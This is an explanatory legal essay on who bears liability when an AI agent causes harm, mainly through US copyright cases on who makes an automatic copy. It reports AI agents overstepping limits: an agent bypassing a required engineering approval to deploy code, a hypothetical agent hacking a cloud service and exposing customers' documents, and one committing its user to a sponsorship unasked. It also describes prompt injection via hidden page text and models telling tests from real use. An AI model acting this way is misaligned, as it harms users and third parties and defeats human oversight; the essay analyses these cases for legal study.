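# Allocating responsibility between user instruction and model action in agentic AI

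## AI agents, the people behind them and the law's basic terms

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal through several steps, choosing actions and using tools such as a browser. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which produces text that a person can use or discard, an agent can send an email, book a flight or publish a page itself. This creates a difficulty for the law of liability, the rules on who must answer for a harm, because a court must hold someone responsible when a person set the goal but a model chose the steps that led to the harm.

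*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to sleep. By morning the agent had, on its own initiative, agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) to get him access. Heyneman could not pay it, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

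### The steps of an agent task

Three parties stand behind most agents. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the business that configures an agent on top of that model and offers or runs it. The user is the person who gives the agent its task. One company can be both developer and deployer, and the term "provider" covers both. Often they are separate firms. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes a market in which businesses that sell agent services mostly get their models from outside suppliers or adapt open-source ones. In *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a working group drawn mostly from the country's legal community used a finer division, listing nine kinds of actor, including the firms that supply individual tools.

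Suppose the writer of a weekly newsletter asks an agent for a short item on a news story. Much of what the agent does will depend on the developer's earlier work. The developer chose the training data, trained and tested the model, and built in safeguards against some kinds of output. Training shapes the model's habits, such as how closely it follows instructions and how readily it asks before acting, and how it handles conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority in a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the higher-ranking instruction should prevail, and that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The model's freedom to choose steps is therefore partly the developer's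 choice.

The deployer turns the model into a product. It writes standing instructions, usually in a "system prompt" that the model receives before anything the user types. It picks the tools, here a browser and access to the newsletter's publishing software. It also decides what the agent may read, write or delete, and when a human must approve. After that the deployer is often absent. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, asks the model to assume that the deployer (which it calls the "operator") is not following the conversation live, and that the user may not be able to see the deployer's instructions. Deployers must also accept Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so they take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. But that promise is part of a contract between two companies, and outsiders generally cannot enforce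 a contract they did not sign, so it does not determine whom a newspaper can sue.

The person instructing an agent may write only a single sentence. Yao describes the usual split this way: "The human controls the 'what'; the agent controls the 'how.'" A more careful person can also control some of the "how", for example by naming the sources to use or telling the agent to ask before it publishes.

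Yao sets out an agent's task on a timeline. The user gives the instruction at time t0, and at t1 the agent breaks it into smaller goals: find coverage of the story, read it, draft the item, publish it. From t2 onwards the agent picks a tool, runs it, takes in the result and, if necessary, revises the plan, until the last step at tn. A model action is a step that the model chose and no person specified. In the newsletter task, the model actions would include choosing the search terms, choosing which results to open, and deciding how much of an article's wording to keep. The writer specified none of these, and could hardly have done so without doing the research first. The agent may depart from what the user meant, or from what the developer expected, at any of these steps.

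Some of the text that steers an agent comes from strangers. The model reads text from every page the agent opens and has to distinguish it from its instructions. A page can contain sentences written for agents that visit it, a technique known as prompt injection. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not commands. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar rule from the first version of OpenAI's document. A model can still fail to follow these rules.

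Human oversight varies between products. Autonomy is the degree to which the model, rather than a person, chooses the steps towards a goal. IMDA considers whether humans approve the intermediate steps or only the result. Someone at the deployer decides whether to require approval before publication, so that the writer sees the item before readers do. Without this requirement, the same model with the same tools has more autonomy.

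### What each party can see and control

The table condenses the working group's longer list and adds the author of a web page, who matters for prompt injection.

| Party | Controls | Usually cannot see or control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and method, safety tests, built-in safeguards, limits on permitted uses | The particular task, the user's wording, later adjustments to the model |
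| Deployer | Standing instructions, tools, permissions, approval points, monitoring | The model's underlying behaviour, how users will rely on the agent |
| User | The goal, the context, limits in the request, approvals that the product offers | The design of the system, often the standing instructions |
| Author of a web page | The text of the page, including any hidden text | Which agents will open it, and for whom |
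| Person harmed | Very little | Nearly everything above |

As IMDA notes, developers have the most control over a model's basic behaviour but know the least about where others will use it, while deployers and users know how it will be used but can do little about that behaviour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers' tests before release can also miss dangerous capabilities, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A developer keeps some control after release if customers reach the model through its servers, because it can cut them off, but it loses that power once it lets people download the model.

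Users could in principle watch every step, but the Singapore group doubted that a layperson using a general-purpose agent could be expected to, because constant watching would undo much of the benefit. Approval requirements can also fail. One member described an agent that had fixed a fault in a company's code and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent bypassed the approval and deployed the fix. This is an anecdote about an unnamed company, but it shows why a control that exists only as a rule is weaker evidence of real control than a technical barrier the agent cannot pass.

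### Why the answer must be a person, a company or no one

A legal person is a human being or an organization that can hold rights and duties, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that since nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, a claimant must find a person or company who is accountable for it. Sometimes there may be none, which the Commission calls a "liability gap". The Commission adds that such a gap is not necessarily a defect, since people cause plenty of harm for which no one is liable, and that the issue is whether a particular gap defeats the purposes of liability.

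Other lawyers start from the same premise. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in final form in July 2026, is a legal statement on harms that nobody intended. According to the law firm Freshfields, its central conclusion is that English law can generally deal with such harms without a wholly new regime for AI. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit predicts that US courts will ask whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorized its conduct. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in a 2026 ruling that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

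In law, attributing an act to someone means treating it as that person's act. Attribution is easiest when the agent does what somebody told it to. A court can then, in IMDA's phrase, "look through" the agent to the person who gave the instruction. Attribution is harder when the agent departs from its instructions or carries them out in a way nobody expected.

Responsibility also depends on how the legal rule is worded. In defamation, for instance, a claimant must show that someone *published* the damaging statement. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the UK taskforce's suggestion that a person could count as publisher if a human reviewed the AI output, or if a business deployed the AI to make public statements. American copyright law has a comparable test, the volitional conduct doctrine, under which a person counts as the maker of a particular copy if their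 conduct was closely enough connected to it.

### Basic terms of liability

Direct liability is liability for one's own wrongful act, while secondary liability is liability for someone else's. If a printer produces pirated books, the printer is directly liable, and a backer who knowingly supplied the press may be secondarily liable. Yao cites section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law on civil wrongs. The section covers a person who acts with another under a common design, who gives substantial help or encouragement to another's breach of duty, or who substantially assists a harmful result while breaching a duty of their own. Secondary liability normally requires a direct wrongdoer, and a model cannot be one because it has no legal duties to breach.

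Liability can also depend on fault or be strict. Under a fault rule, the claimant must show that the defendant acted wrongly, whether on purpose or through carelessness. The most common fault rule is negligence, which requires a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, and damage that the breach caused and that is not too remote from it. Strict liability requires no proof of fault. IMDA gives the example of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Liability for direct copyright infringement in the United States is also strict. Someone who copies a protected text, honestly believing it is free to use, still infringes, so liability can depend heavily on who counts as the copier.

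The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when everyone was careful. The Singapore group imagined a user, Alice, who tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight and to ask her before any high-impact action. The cloud service that holds her details is down for maintenance. The agent works out that Alice is asleep and that the class may fill up, so it hacks the service and exposes other customers' documents, which leads to identity theft. If the developer, the deployer and Alice all took reasonable care, a negligence claim fails against each of them, and the customers bear their own losses. Strict liability would let the customers recover from someone. The group disagreed about whether that would be wise. Some members valued the compensation, while others feared open-ended liability and objected that firms that had invested in safeguards would be treated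 no better than firms that had not.

Under either rule, the claimant must usually prove causation, which has two parts. One is factual causation, which means that the harm would not have happened but for the conduct. This test excludes few of the people behind an agent, because the agent would have no model without the developer, no tools without the deployer and no task without the user. The test can be very hard to apply to a particular instruction. To learn whether an agent would have copied an article without a certain line in its system prompt, one would need to know why the model acted as it did, and the Law Commission warns that this may be unknown. Running the task again may not settle this, because the model can take different steps the second time.

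A proximate cause is one connected closely enough to a harm for the law to hold the person behind it responsible. The main test is whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. English lawyers call this legal causation. A superseding cause is a later event that relieves an earlier actor of responsibility. If a careless driver breaks a pedestrian's leg and lightning then strikes the hospital where the pedestrian is being treated, the driver is liable for the broken leg but probably not for any injury from the lightning. The Law Commission thinks defendants may describe an AI system's unpredicted output as a superseding cause, which it calls an "intervening cause". Where several parties remain liable for one harm, apportionment divides the fault among them, usually by percentage.

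### The newsletter example

Suppose that, in response to the writer's request for a news item, the agent finds a newspaper's article on the story and publishes most of it word for word in the newsletter. The newspaper owns the copyright and gave no permission, and nobody read the item before it went out. The developer, the deployer and the writer are separate parties. The published text is the same in all four variants of the example, but the cause of the copying differs.

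In variant 1, the model chose how to find the text and get it into the newsletter, but the writer had told the agent to copy the article.

In variant 2, the writer asked the agent to summarize the article in new words, but the agent copied it. The deployer's standing instructions did not mention copying, and no web page interfered.

Variant 3 concerns the deployer, which had given the agent standing instructions to reproduce its sources at length. The writer could not see these instructions and asked only for an item on the story. The deployer did not know that this article existed or that the writer would ask about it.

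In variant 4, the writer again asked only for an item, and the standing instructions were ordinary. A web page the agent opened contained hidden white-on-white text telling it to copy the newspaper's article in full. The developer had trained the model to treat such text as information, not instructions, but the training failed this time. The page's author wanted the article copied, did not know the writer or the newsletter, and may be impossible to find.

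## How courts decided who makes an automatic copy

The American Copyright Act gives a copyright owner exclusive rights, including to reproduce a work, distribute copies, and perform or display the work in public. Anyone who exercises one of these rights without permission or a legal excuse is a direct infringer. In most lawsuits the parties agree on who did the copying and argue about whether it was lawful. Once machines began to copy automatically, a defendant could admit that an infringing copy was on its computer and still deny having made it.

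Most of the law on this point comes from the federal appeals courts, or "circuits". Each circuit covers one region and binds only the trial courts there. But the volitional conduct doctrine started in a trial court in California.

### Netcom and the Usenet servers

Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister who had become a critic of the church, posted parts of L. Ron Hubbard's writings to a discussion group on Usenet, a worldwide network of message boards. He posted by dialling into a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from home for about 500 paying users. The board reached the internet through Netcom, a large access provider. Software automatically stored each message briefly on Klemesrud's computer, copied it to Netcom's, and passed it from server to server until, within hours, every Usenet site had it. Netcom's system kept messages for eleven days and Klemesrud's for three. The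 copyright owners asked Klemesrud and Netcom to stop Erlich, and when neither did, sued them as well as him.

In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc*, Judge Whyte (1995) found that Netcom's computers held copies. An earlier appeals decision, *MAI v. Peak*, had treated even loading a program into working memory as copying. Netcom's ignorance was no defense, because liability is strict. But the judge distinguished *MAI*, where a repair technician had started the copying by switching on a customer's computer. Netcom had only installed and maintained a system that copied everything sent through it, without human intervention. Whyte compared the company to the owner of a copying machine who lets the public use it. If a customer copies a protected work, courts assess the owner for contributory infringement, a form of secondary liability. Even under a strict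 liability statute, the judge wrote, there should be "some element of volition or causation", and there is none where a third party merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy.

The court's reasoning was partly practical. Netcom had done only what every other Usenet server did, so a ruling against it would have made them all infringers. The court saw no need for that result, because Erlich was already directly liable for the same copies.

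The copyright owners also argued, more narrowly, that Netcom was directly liable at least for the copies it left in place after they warned it. Judge Whyte replied that a warning cannot determine who made a copy, and he ruled for Netcom on direct infringement. The warning could matter to contributory infringement, which depends on knowledge, and he allowed that claim to continue.

### LoopNet and the employee who clicked "accept"

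Nobody at Netcom looked at the messages, but employees at LoopNet, a website where real estate brokers advertised commercial property, checked photographs before they were added to listings. Brokers had to promise that the copyright owner had agreed before uploading a photograph to a LoopNet folder. An employee then looked at it, usually for a few seconds, to see whether it showed commercial property and whether it carried an obvious sign of someone else's copyright, such as a notice. The employee either deleted the photograph or clicked "accept", and the software attached accepted photographs to the listing. By September 2001, CoStar, a property information company, had found more than 300 of its own photographs among the roughly 33,000 on the site.

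CoStar argued that *Netcom* had been a stopgap to save the early internet, and that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, had replaced it. The DMCA limits the liability of online services for material their users store, on conditions such as prompt removal after a proper notice. CoStar said LoopNet could not meet these conditions for many of the photographs. The Fourth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that the DMCA had not replaced *Netcom*. Niemeyer (2004) pointed out in *CoStar Group v. LoopNet, Inc* that the DMCA expressly preserves a service's other defences. A court must therefore first decide whether the service infringed, and needs to consult the DMCA only if it did.

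On that first step, the majority treated *Netcom* as a reading of the Copyright Act that applied beyond the internet. The owner of a machine that others use for illegal copying is directly liable only if the owner's own conduct has "a nexus sufficiently close and causal to the illegal copying". The majority compared a service that responds automatically to its users, regardless of what they send, to a telephone company carrying a conversation.

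The majority accepted that employees acted volitionally when they blocked photographs, but held that this was not copying. The employees did not search for photographs to duplicate. The majority compared LoopNet to a copy shop whose guard stops anyone bringing in an obviously protected work. The screening also helped copyright owners, and LoopNet had extended it in response to CoStar's complaints.

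Judge Gregory, dissenting, thought the guard was the wrong comparison because no photograph could appear until an employee approved it. He compared the process to that of a printed magazine instead. A reader submits Edward Steichen's famous 1905 photograph of the Flatiron Building and signs a form falsely stating that the rights are in order. An intern looks at it for a few seconds, does not recognize it, fixes the file format and approves it for the next issue. Gregory argued that nobody would excuse the magazine because the intern had been quick or because the reader had started the process. In his view, the *Netcom* defence covered only passive, automatic systems, and a company remained responsible for its own choice even when a user had made an earlier one.

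Gregory was right that the click decided whether the photograph appeared. But under his rule, a company that checks material before publishing it would face direct liability, while a company that never checks would avoid it. Magazine publishers have always faced that risk, but it would discourage online services from adding human approval. The majority's answer depended on a check so brief and crude that the judges called it insignificant, so it offers little protection to an editor who reads an item properly and decides to run it.

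### Cablevision and the person who presses the button

In *Netcom* and *CoStar*, users supplied the infringing material. In March 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a service in which it supplied the programmes as well as the machine. Customers who already used video recorders at home could instead record onto hard disks at Cablevision's facility, using an ordinary remote control and cable box. Cablevision split its programme stream in two, sending one part to homes as usual and the other through temporary memory called buffers. At the first server, software checked whether any customer had asked to record a programme. If so, it saved a copy in the disk space reserved for that customer.

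Film studios and television networks sued Cablevision for direct infringement only, and Cablevision gave up any defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. The case was therefore almost entirely about who makes a copy. The trial court decided that Cablevision did, because it owned and maintained the equipment, had a continuing relationship with its customers, and chose the channels they could record.

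The Second Circuit reversed that decision in *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), usually known as *Cablevision*. It identified two pieces of volitional conduct. Cablevision designed, housed and maintained a system that existed only to produce copies, and a customer ordered that system to copy a specific programme. With a video cassette recorder (VCR), the court thought it clear that "the person who actually presses the button" makes the recording, not the machine's manufacturer or owner. It saw no good reason to treat a Cablevision customer differently because the recorder was in the company's building.

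The trial court had compared Cablevision to a copy shop that makes course packs. In a leading case of that type, a professor supplied the readings and the shop did everything else, and there was little dispute that the shop infringed directly. The Second Circuit rejected the comparison because a copy shop's employee volitionally operates the copier at the customer's request, whereas Cablevision's customers gave commands to a system that "automatically obeys commands and engages in no volitional conduct". The court therefore considered Cablevision closer to a shop that charges customers to use its photocopiers themselves.

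In this passage, the court divides intermediaries into human employees, who can count as the maker of a copy, and machines, which cannot. It assumes that a machine does what the customer commanded. In 2008 the court had no reason to consider a machine that chooses how to carry out a request, as an AI agent does.

The court had more difficulty with Cablevision's choice of channels, which it conceded brought the company closer to the copying than an internet provider or a copy shop whose customers bring their own originals. But Cablevision had no control over which programmes the channels carried or when, whereas in a video-on-demand service it selected the individual programmes itself. The court also noted that a company that did a great deal to help could still be contributorily liable. It left open whether a contribution could ever be "so great" that the contributor became directly liable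 for a copy someone else had made.

The court did not excuse everything the system did just because a customer pressed a button. Everyone agreed that Cablevision itself put programming into the buffers, since this happened whether or not any customer wanted a recording. Cablevision avoided liability for this buffering because the Act counts something as a copy only if it lasts for more than a "transitory duration", and no data stayed in a buffer for longer than 1.2 seconds.

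### Dish and a standing order for every evening

Customers in *Cablevision* chose individual programmes to record. The satellite company Dish Network let its customers record the whole evening schedule of four national networks with PrimeTime Anytime, a feature of its Hopper set-top box. Once a customer switched the feature on, the box recorded all four networks every night and kept the recordings for eight days, unless the customer changed the settings.

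Dish retained considerable control. It set the start and end times and changed them for events such as the 2012 Olympics. Customers could cancel a night's recording only until 15 minutes before it began. Pressing "delete" removed the programme from the customer's menu, but the recording stayed on the disk until the period ended. Fox, whose programmes were among those recorded, argued that this daily involvement made Dish the maker of the copies, alone or together with its customers.

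Judge Thomas (2014), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Fox Broadcasting Company, Inc., et al v. Dish Network L.L.C., et al*, rejected the argument. Dish's system created a copy "only in response to the user's command", and operating such a system did not mean that the operator caused the copying. Dish's control over timing and storage might matter to a secondary claim, or perhaps to a direct one, but it did not establish that Dish had made these copies. The decision is weaker authority than its wording suggests because the appeals court considered only whether the trial judge had abused her discretion in refusing Fox a preliminary injunction, an order stopping the conduct before trial.

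The same lawsuit also covered copies that Dish made for itself, which no customer had ordered. Its technicians marked the start and end of commercials so that customers could skip them, and the company recorded Fox's evening programmes to test the markings. The trial court thought Dish had probably infringed directly by making those test copies, but it refused an injunction because Fox had not shown that they would cause irreparable harm.

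Of all these cases, *Dish* has the loosest connection between a user's instruction and any particular work. Someone who switched on the feature in March could have a copy in May of a programme that had not been announced when they switched it on. This helps a provider argue that a user can be responsible for copies covered only by a general instruction. But users in *Dish* did ask the box to record, so the case does not deal with a machine that copies when its user asked for something else.

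### Aereo's antennas

Aereo built its business around the distinction that had protected Cablevision. According to the Supreme Court's opinions in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the company kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a central warehouse. When a subscriber picked a programme on Aereo's website, a server reserved one antenna for that subscriber and tuned it to the broadcast. Other equipment converted the signal into data for the internet, and a server saved the data in the subscriber's own folder. The system then streamed the programme from that folder to the subscriber, a few seconds behind the live broadcast.

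If two people watched the same programme, Aereo used two antennas, made two copies and sent two streams. This duplication made little engineering sense, but it was meant to take advantage of *Cablevision*, which had also held that playing a recording back from one customer's own copy, to that customer alone, was not a performance "to the public". The Second Circuit followed that precedent and ruled for Aereo. The broadcasters appealed to the Supreme Court, which considered only whether Aereo infringed their right to perform their programmes publicly, not their separate right to reproduce them.

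Aereo argued that it merely supplied equipment, like a home antenna and recorder, and that its subscribers did the performing. Justice Breyer, writing for six of the nine justices, answered with the history of cable television. In 1968 the Court had held that a company running cables from its hilltop antennas to customers' homes did not perform the programmes, because it only improved the customers' reception. In 1974 it reached the same result for signals brought from hundreds of miles away. Congress amended the Copyright Act in 1976 largely to reverse those two decisions. Under the amended law, a person performs a television programme by showing its images or making its sounds audible, so broadcaster and viewer can both perform the same programme. Congress also provided that anyone who transmits a performance to the public, "by means of any device or process", performs publicly, and it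 created a compulsory licence with fees for cable companies.

The majority held that Aereo also performed, because it was so similar to those cable companies. Breyer acknowledged one difference, which was that the cable systems had sent out programmes constantly, while Aereo's equipment did nothing until a subscriber clicked. But he reasoned that cable customers had also chosen what to watch, by turning a knob on the television, and that neither subscribers nor broadcasters would notice whether the signal was already being sent or started with the click.

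The majority also held that Aereo performed "publicly" because it communicated the same images and sounds to many people who did not know one another. The majority considered the use of separate streams from separate copies to be simply Aereo's process for transmitting them.

Breyer limited the ruling. He wrote that in cases about other kinds of service, a user's part in operating the equipment and choosing the content "may well bear on" whether the provider performs. The Court did not rule on cloud storage or remote recorders like Cablevision's.

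### Scalia's copy shop with a library card

Justice Scalia, joined by two colleagues, would have decided the case with the volitional conduct rule, under which a defendant is directly liable only for a volitional act directed at the plaintiff's copyrighted material. With automated services, he wrote, direct liability usually depends on who selects the content. At a copy shop, one customer may copy a child's drawings and another an artist's protected photographs, but each customer brings the original and starts the machine. A video-on-demand service such as Netflix also responds automatically when a customer presses a button, but Netflix has chosen and arranged the films it offers. Scalia regarded that selection as a volitional act directed at those works.

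Aereo did not exactly fit either description. Scalia called it "a copy shop that provides its patrons with a library card", because it gave subscribers access to whatever was being broadcast, copyrighted or not, and did not assemble its own catalogue. He accepted that operating the system was a volitional act and that the performances would not have happened without it. But the same is true of any copy shop, and he thought causing the performances in that way was plainly not enough for direct liability.

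Scalia thought Aereo might still deserve to lose. He shared the majority's feeling that its conduct "ought not to be allowed", and stressed that claims of secondary liability and of unlawful reproduction were still undecided. In his account, the volitional conduct rule determines which type of claim applies and does not excuse the defendant. Without it, he argued, there would be no distinction between a direct infringer and someone who helps one. He also complained that the majority's test, which he nicknamed "looks-like-cable-TV", gave lower courts no way to tell which other services it covered. If live television was the essential feature, Aereo could avoid the test by making all viewers wait until a programme had finished.

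Breyer did not directly answer Scalia's description of the volitional conduct rule, and he neither adopted nor rejected the rule. But he held a company liable even though its system acted only when a customer pressed a button. After the June 2014 decision, copyright owners could plausibly argue that the rule no longer applied.

### The doctrine after Aereo

Perfect 10, which owned tens of thousands of adult photographs, tried that argument in a dispute much like *Netcom*, two decades later. Users had posted its pictures to Usenet, and Giganews's servers had automatically copied and stored them. Giganews exercised some control, for instance by blocking duplicates and messages identified as child abuse material, but it had not chosen or posted any of Perfect 10's pictures. In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Giganews, Inc.* (2017), the Ninth Circuit confirmed that a claimant must still prove volitional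 conduct and held that Perfect 10 had not done so. The court defined volition as causation, not deliberate choice, a definition that others dispute. EFF (2017), which had supported Giganews in the case, noted that Aereo's service was quite different and that Aereo itself may have engaged in volitional conduct.

Two months later the Fifth Circuit adopted the requirement. T&S Software ran an online forum about hair and beauty, where users posted three celebrity photographs without permission. The company learned of them from the lawsuit and promptly took them down. It could not use the DMCA's protection because it had never named an agent to receive copyright complaints, as that law requires. The photographs' owners argued that T&S was liable whether or not it had acted volitionally, and they did not claim that it had.

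Judge Southwick (2017), in *BWP Media USA, Inc. v. T & S Software Associates, Inc.*, disagreed. He quoted the Ninth Circuit's remark that it "would be folly to presume" that *Aereo* had implicitly thrown out the requirement, since the majority had limited its ruling and had itself distinguished performing from supplying equipment. He observed that every circuit to address the issue had adopted some version of the doctrine. He also argued that Aereo lost because it had provided access to the programmes as well as the machinery, and so had taken an active part, whereas T&S's users had found the photographs elsewhere and merely stored them on its forum.

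That explanation reconciles *Aereo* with *Netcom*, but it fits *Cablevision* less well, because the company there also supplied the programmes its customers recorded. The difference between the copying and performance rights better reconciles *Aereo* with *Cablevision*. The Second Circuit warned in *Cablevision* in 2008 that deciding who copies need not settle who performs, because the Act defines the two rights differently. In *Aereo*, the Supreme Court relied on Congress's decision to bring cable transmission within the performance right. No similar history shows that Congress meant to treat the owner of a recording machine as the maker of each recording.

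### Choice, command and the purpose of the machine

Scalia gave the most weight to who chose the work, and that explains many of the results. Erlich chose the Hubbard texts, brokers chose the property photographs, and Cablevision chose channels but not programmes. But choice cannot be the whole test. The professor chose every reading in the course pack, yet the copy shop was liable because its own staff ran the machine. A Dish customer chose only a block of airtime, yet the court held that the customer made the copy.

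In *Dish*, the customer's command mattered more. The provider won because nothing was recorded until the customer switched the feature on, but it probably infringed when its own staff recorded programmes for tests. *Aereo* shows that a customer's click does not always protect the provider, at least where the claim concerns public performance.

The system's purpose has had a less consistent effect. Whyte and Niemeyer both relied on the fact that the services treated all material alike, which can be true even of a machine built only to copy. The trial judge in *Cablevision* thought it important that the recorder was designed to copy, but the appeals court replied that VCRs and photocopiers are too. It considered purpose more relevant to secondary liability, which is where the Supreme Court had addressed it in *Sony v. Universal* (1984), a case about home video recorders. In *Aereo*, by contrast,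 the majority held that a service designed to deliver broadcast television performed the programs itself because it resembled a cable company.

In variant 1 of the newsletter example, the writer both selected the newspaper's article and told the agent to copy it. In variant 2, the writer selected the article but told the agent to summarize it, so the agent did not obey its user in the way the *Cablevision* court assumed a copying system would. The deployer in variant 3 had told the agent to reproduce its sources at length but had not chosen any particular source. That resembles Cablevision's control over channels, except that Cablevision's customers had asked for copies and the writer had not. In variant 4, the only person who both chose the article and wanted it copied was the author of the hidden text, who neither owned the system nor was its customer. None of these courts had to decide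 whether someone in that position had made the copy.

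## What volition means in copyright law

The appeals courts that have considered the volitional conduct requirement accept it in some form but disagree about what it requires, and their opinions contain at least three tests. Under the button test, the maker of a copy is the person who gave the machine the final command to produce it. The causation test treats volition as another name for proximate cause, so anyone whose conduct was closely enough connected to the infringement counts as a maker. Under the control test, a company that runs a copying system makes a copy if it selected the material, instigated the copying, or controlled the copying beyond running the system in general.

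When someone lays a magazine on a photocopier and presses start, all three tests identify the same person. The tests can identify different people when one person selects the work, another designs the machine and a third gives the command.

### The person who pressed the button

In *Cablevision*, the Second Circuit used the phrase "the person who actually presses the button" to describe the operator of a home video recorder. In 2022, in *ABKCO v. Sagan*, the same court applied this test to William Sagan, who had acquired a large collection of bootleg concert films from the 1960s and 1970s. Clarida (2025) recounts in *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"* that Sagan knew about the licensing problem, personally chose which concerts to sell as downloads, and told his chief technology officer to digitize and post them. The trial court held both Sagan and his company directly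 liable to the music publishers. The Second Circuit reversed the ruling against Sagan because the evidence showed only that he had given instructions and made plans, not that he had pressed the button. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Clarida, a copyright lawyer, thinks the court turned a passing description into a rule. He contrasts the decision with a 2012 First Circuit case in which Archbishop Gregory told a colleague to post a monastery's copyrighted works online. That court held the archbishop directly liable but did not decide whether the law requires volition.

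The publishers in *ABKCO* also relied on the Copyright Act, which gives owners the exclusive right "to do and to authorize" copying. Sagan had plainly authorized the copying. But as Clarida points out, according to the House report on the Act, Congress included "to authorize" to remove doubt about the liability of contributory infringers. An order to copy can therefore be unlawful and still fall under secondary liability.

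The button test, though easy to apply, does not fit other decisions well. LoopNet's employees clicked "accept" on each photograph, but the court held that LoopNet had not copied them. In *Quantum v. Sprint* (2009), computers copied a program into memory whenever they started up. Sprint argued that this automatic copying was not volitional, but the Fourth Circuit held the company responsible because its employees had instigated it. The judges in these cases looked for whoever began the process, who may not be the last person to press a button.

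### The disagreement in Polyvore

The fullest judicial argument about what volition means is in the Second Circuit's *BWP Media USA Inc. v. Polyvore, Inc.* (2019), where each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. Polyvore ran a website where users made digital collages about fashion and art. A tool called the Clipper let them take images from other sites. BWP, which licensed celebrity photographs to publications, sued over at least 79 of its pictures. Its lawyer produced a spreadsheet of other images on the site, each of which appeared at nine web addresses. One address held the picture the user had clipped, and the other eight held the same picture in different sizes, which no user had requested.

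The trial judge had ruled for Polyvore without a trial. All three appeals judges agreed to send the case back so that the trial court could find out whether Polyvore had made extra copies of BWP's photographs and, if so, why. They disagreed about why those copies might matter.

Judge Walker, who had also written *Cablevision*, gave volition its dictionary meaning of making a choice. He reasoned that if a system automatically makes one copy of an image that a user has picked, the user has made that copy, but the operator may have made any further copies that the user did not request. He relied on *MP3tunes* (2016), which concerned an online music storage service. Whenever a user uploaded a song, the company's software also fetched the album's cover art, often without the user's knowledge. The court upheld a jury's verdict that the company had directly infringed copyright in the covers.

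Judge Newman saw no reason to give volition "a meaning separate from 'causation'". Infringement is a tort, or civil wrong, and people are liable for a tort only if they caused the injury, alone or with others. If an operator and a user cause a copy together, both are directly liable. Newman therefore would not rule out Polyvore's liability even for the one copy that each user had requested. A court might find that Polyvore knew people would use the Clipper on celebrity photographs, many of them copyrighted. Polyvore also had a continuing relationship with its customers, unlike a copy shop. But Newman accepted that courts should not deter developers from building useful systems, and that no clear principles yet determined when an operator shared liability with a user.

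Walker had several objections to Newman's approach. He found support for volition in the Copyright Act's text but none for proximate cause, which he considered a negligence concept about foreseeable risks that does not belong in a strict liability tort. The term "proximate cause" also confuses people so badly that the drafters of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* want to abandon it. And secondary liability already covers an operator that knowingly helps users infringe without selecting or copying anything itself.

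Clarida answers the point about strict liability with the example of dynamite. A person who works with dynamite is liable for the harm it does, however careful they were, but a court must still decide who was working with it. The example shows that strict liability needs some test of causation, but not that the test should include foreseeability, which was Walker's main concern.

Judge Pooler thought the choice between volition and causation mattered less than whether Polyvore was "sufficiently tied to the act of copying". She objected to Walker's distinction between one requested copy and several unrequested ones. Websites routinely store a picture in different sizes so that it displays properly on different devices, and she thought the number of copies did not matter if the machine was simply a passive agent. *MP3tunes* was different in her view, because that system searched for copyrighted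 covers that the user had neither requested nor supplied. Her criticism is persuasive for resizing, which gives users what they asked for in a more convenient form, but less so for a system that produces something its user did not want.

### Selection and control in Zillow

A month before *Polyvore*, the Ninth Circuit had combined the causation and control tests in *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* Judge McKeown (2019) equated volition with proximate cause, and wrote that a copyright owner must provide evidence that the defendant selected material, instigated the copying, or exercised control "other than by general operation" of its website. VHT, a photography studio, had licensed its photographs of houses to estate agents for marketing particular properties, and it sued the property website Zillow over two uses of them.

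One claim concerned 54,257 photographs that stayed on Zillow's listing pages after the houses had sold. Agents and listing services had chosen and uploaded all of them, and had told Zillow which ones it could keep after a sale. Zillow's software followed that information. If it received the same photograph from several sources, it gave priority to the version with permanent rights. McKeown held that Zillow had neither selected the photographs nor controlled them beyond the website's general operation. She also credited the company with designing its system to avoid infringement.

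VHT argued that Zillow had at least made a conscious choice when it left photographs up after a warning. In *Netcom*, the court had answered a similar argument by saying that a warning cannot determine who made a copy. McKeown relied instead on the fact that Zillow had promptly asked for the contracts it needed to check VHT's rights, and VHT had sued without supplying them. Her answer leaves some room for a claim against a company that ignores a specific and well-supported warning.

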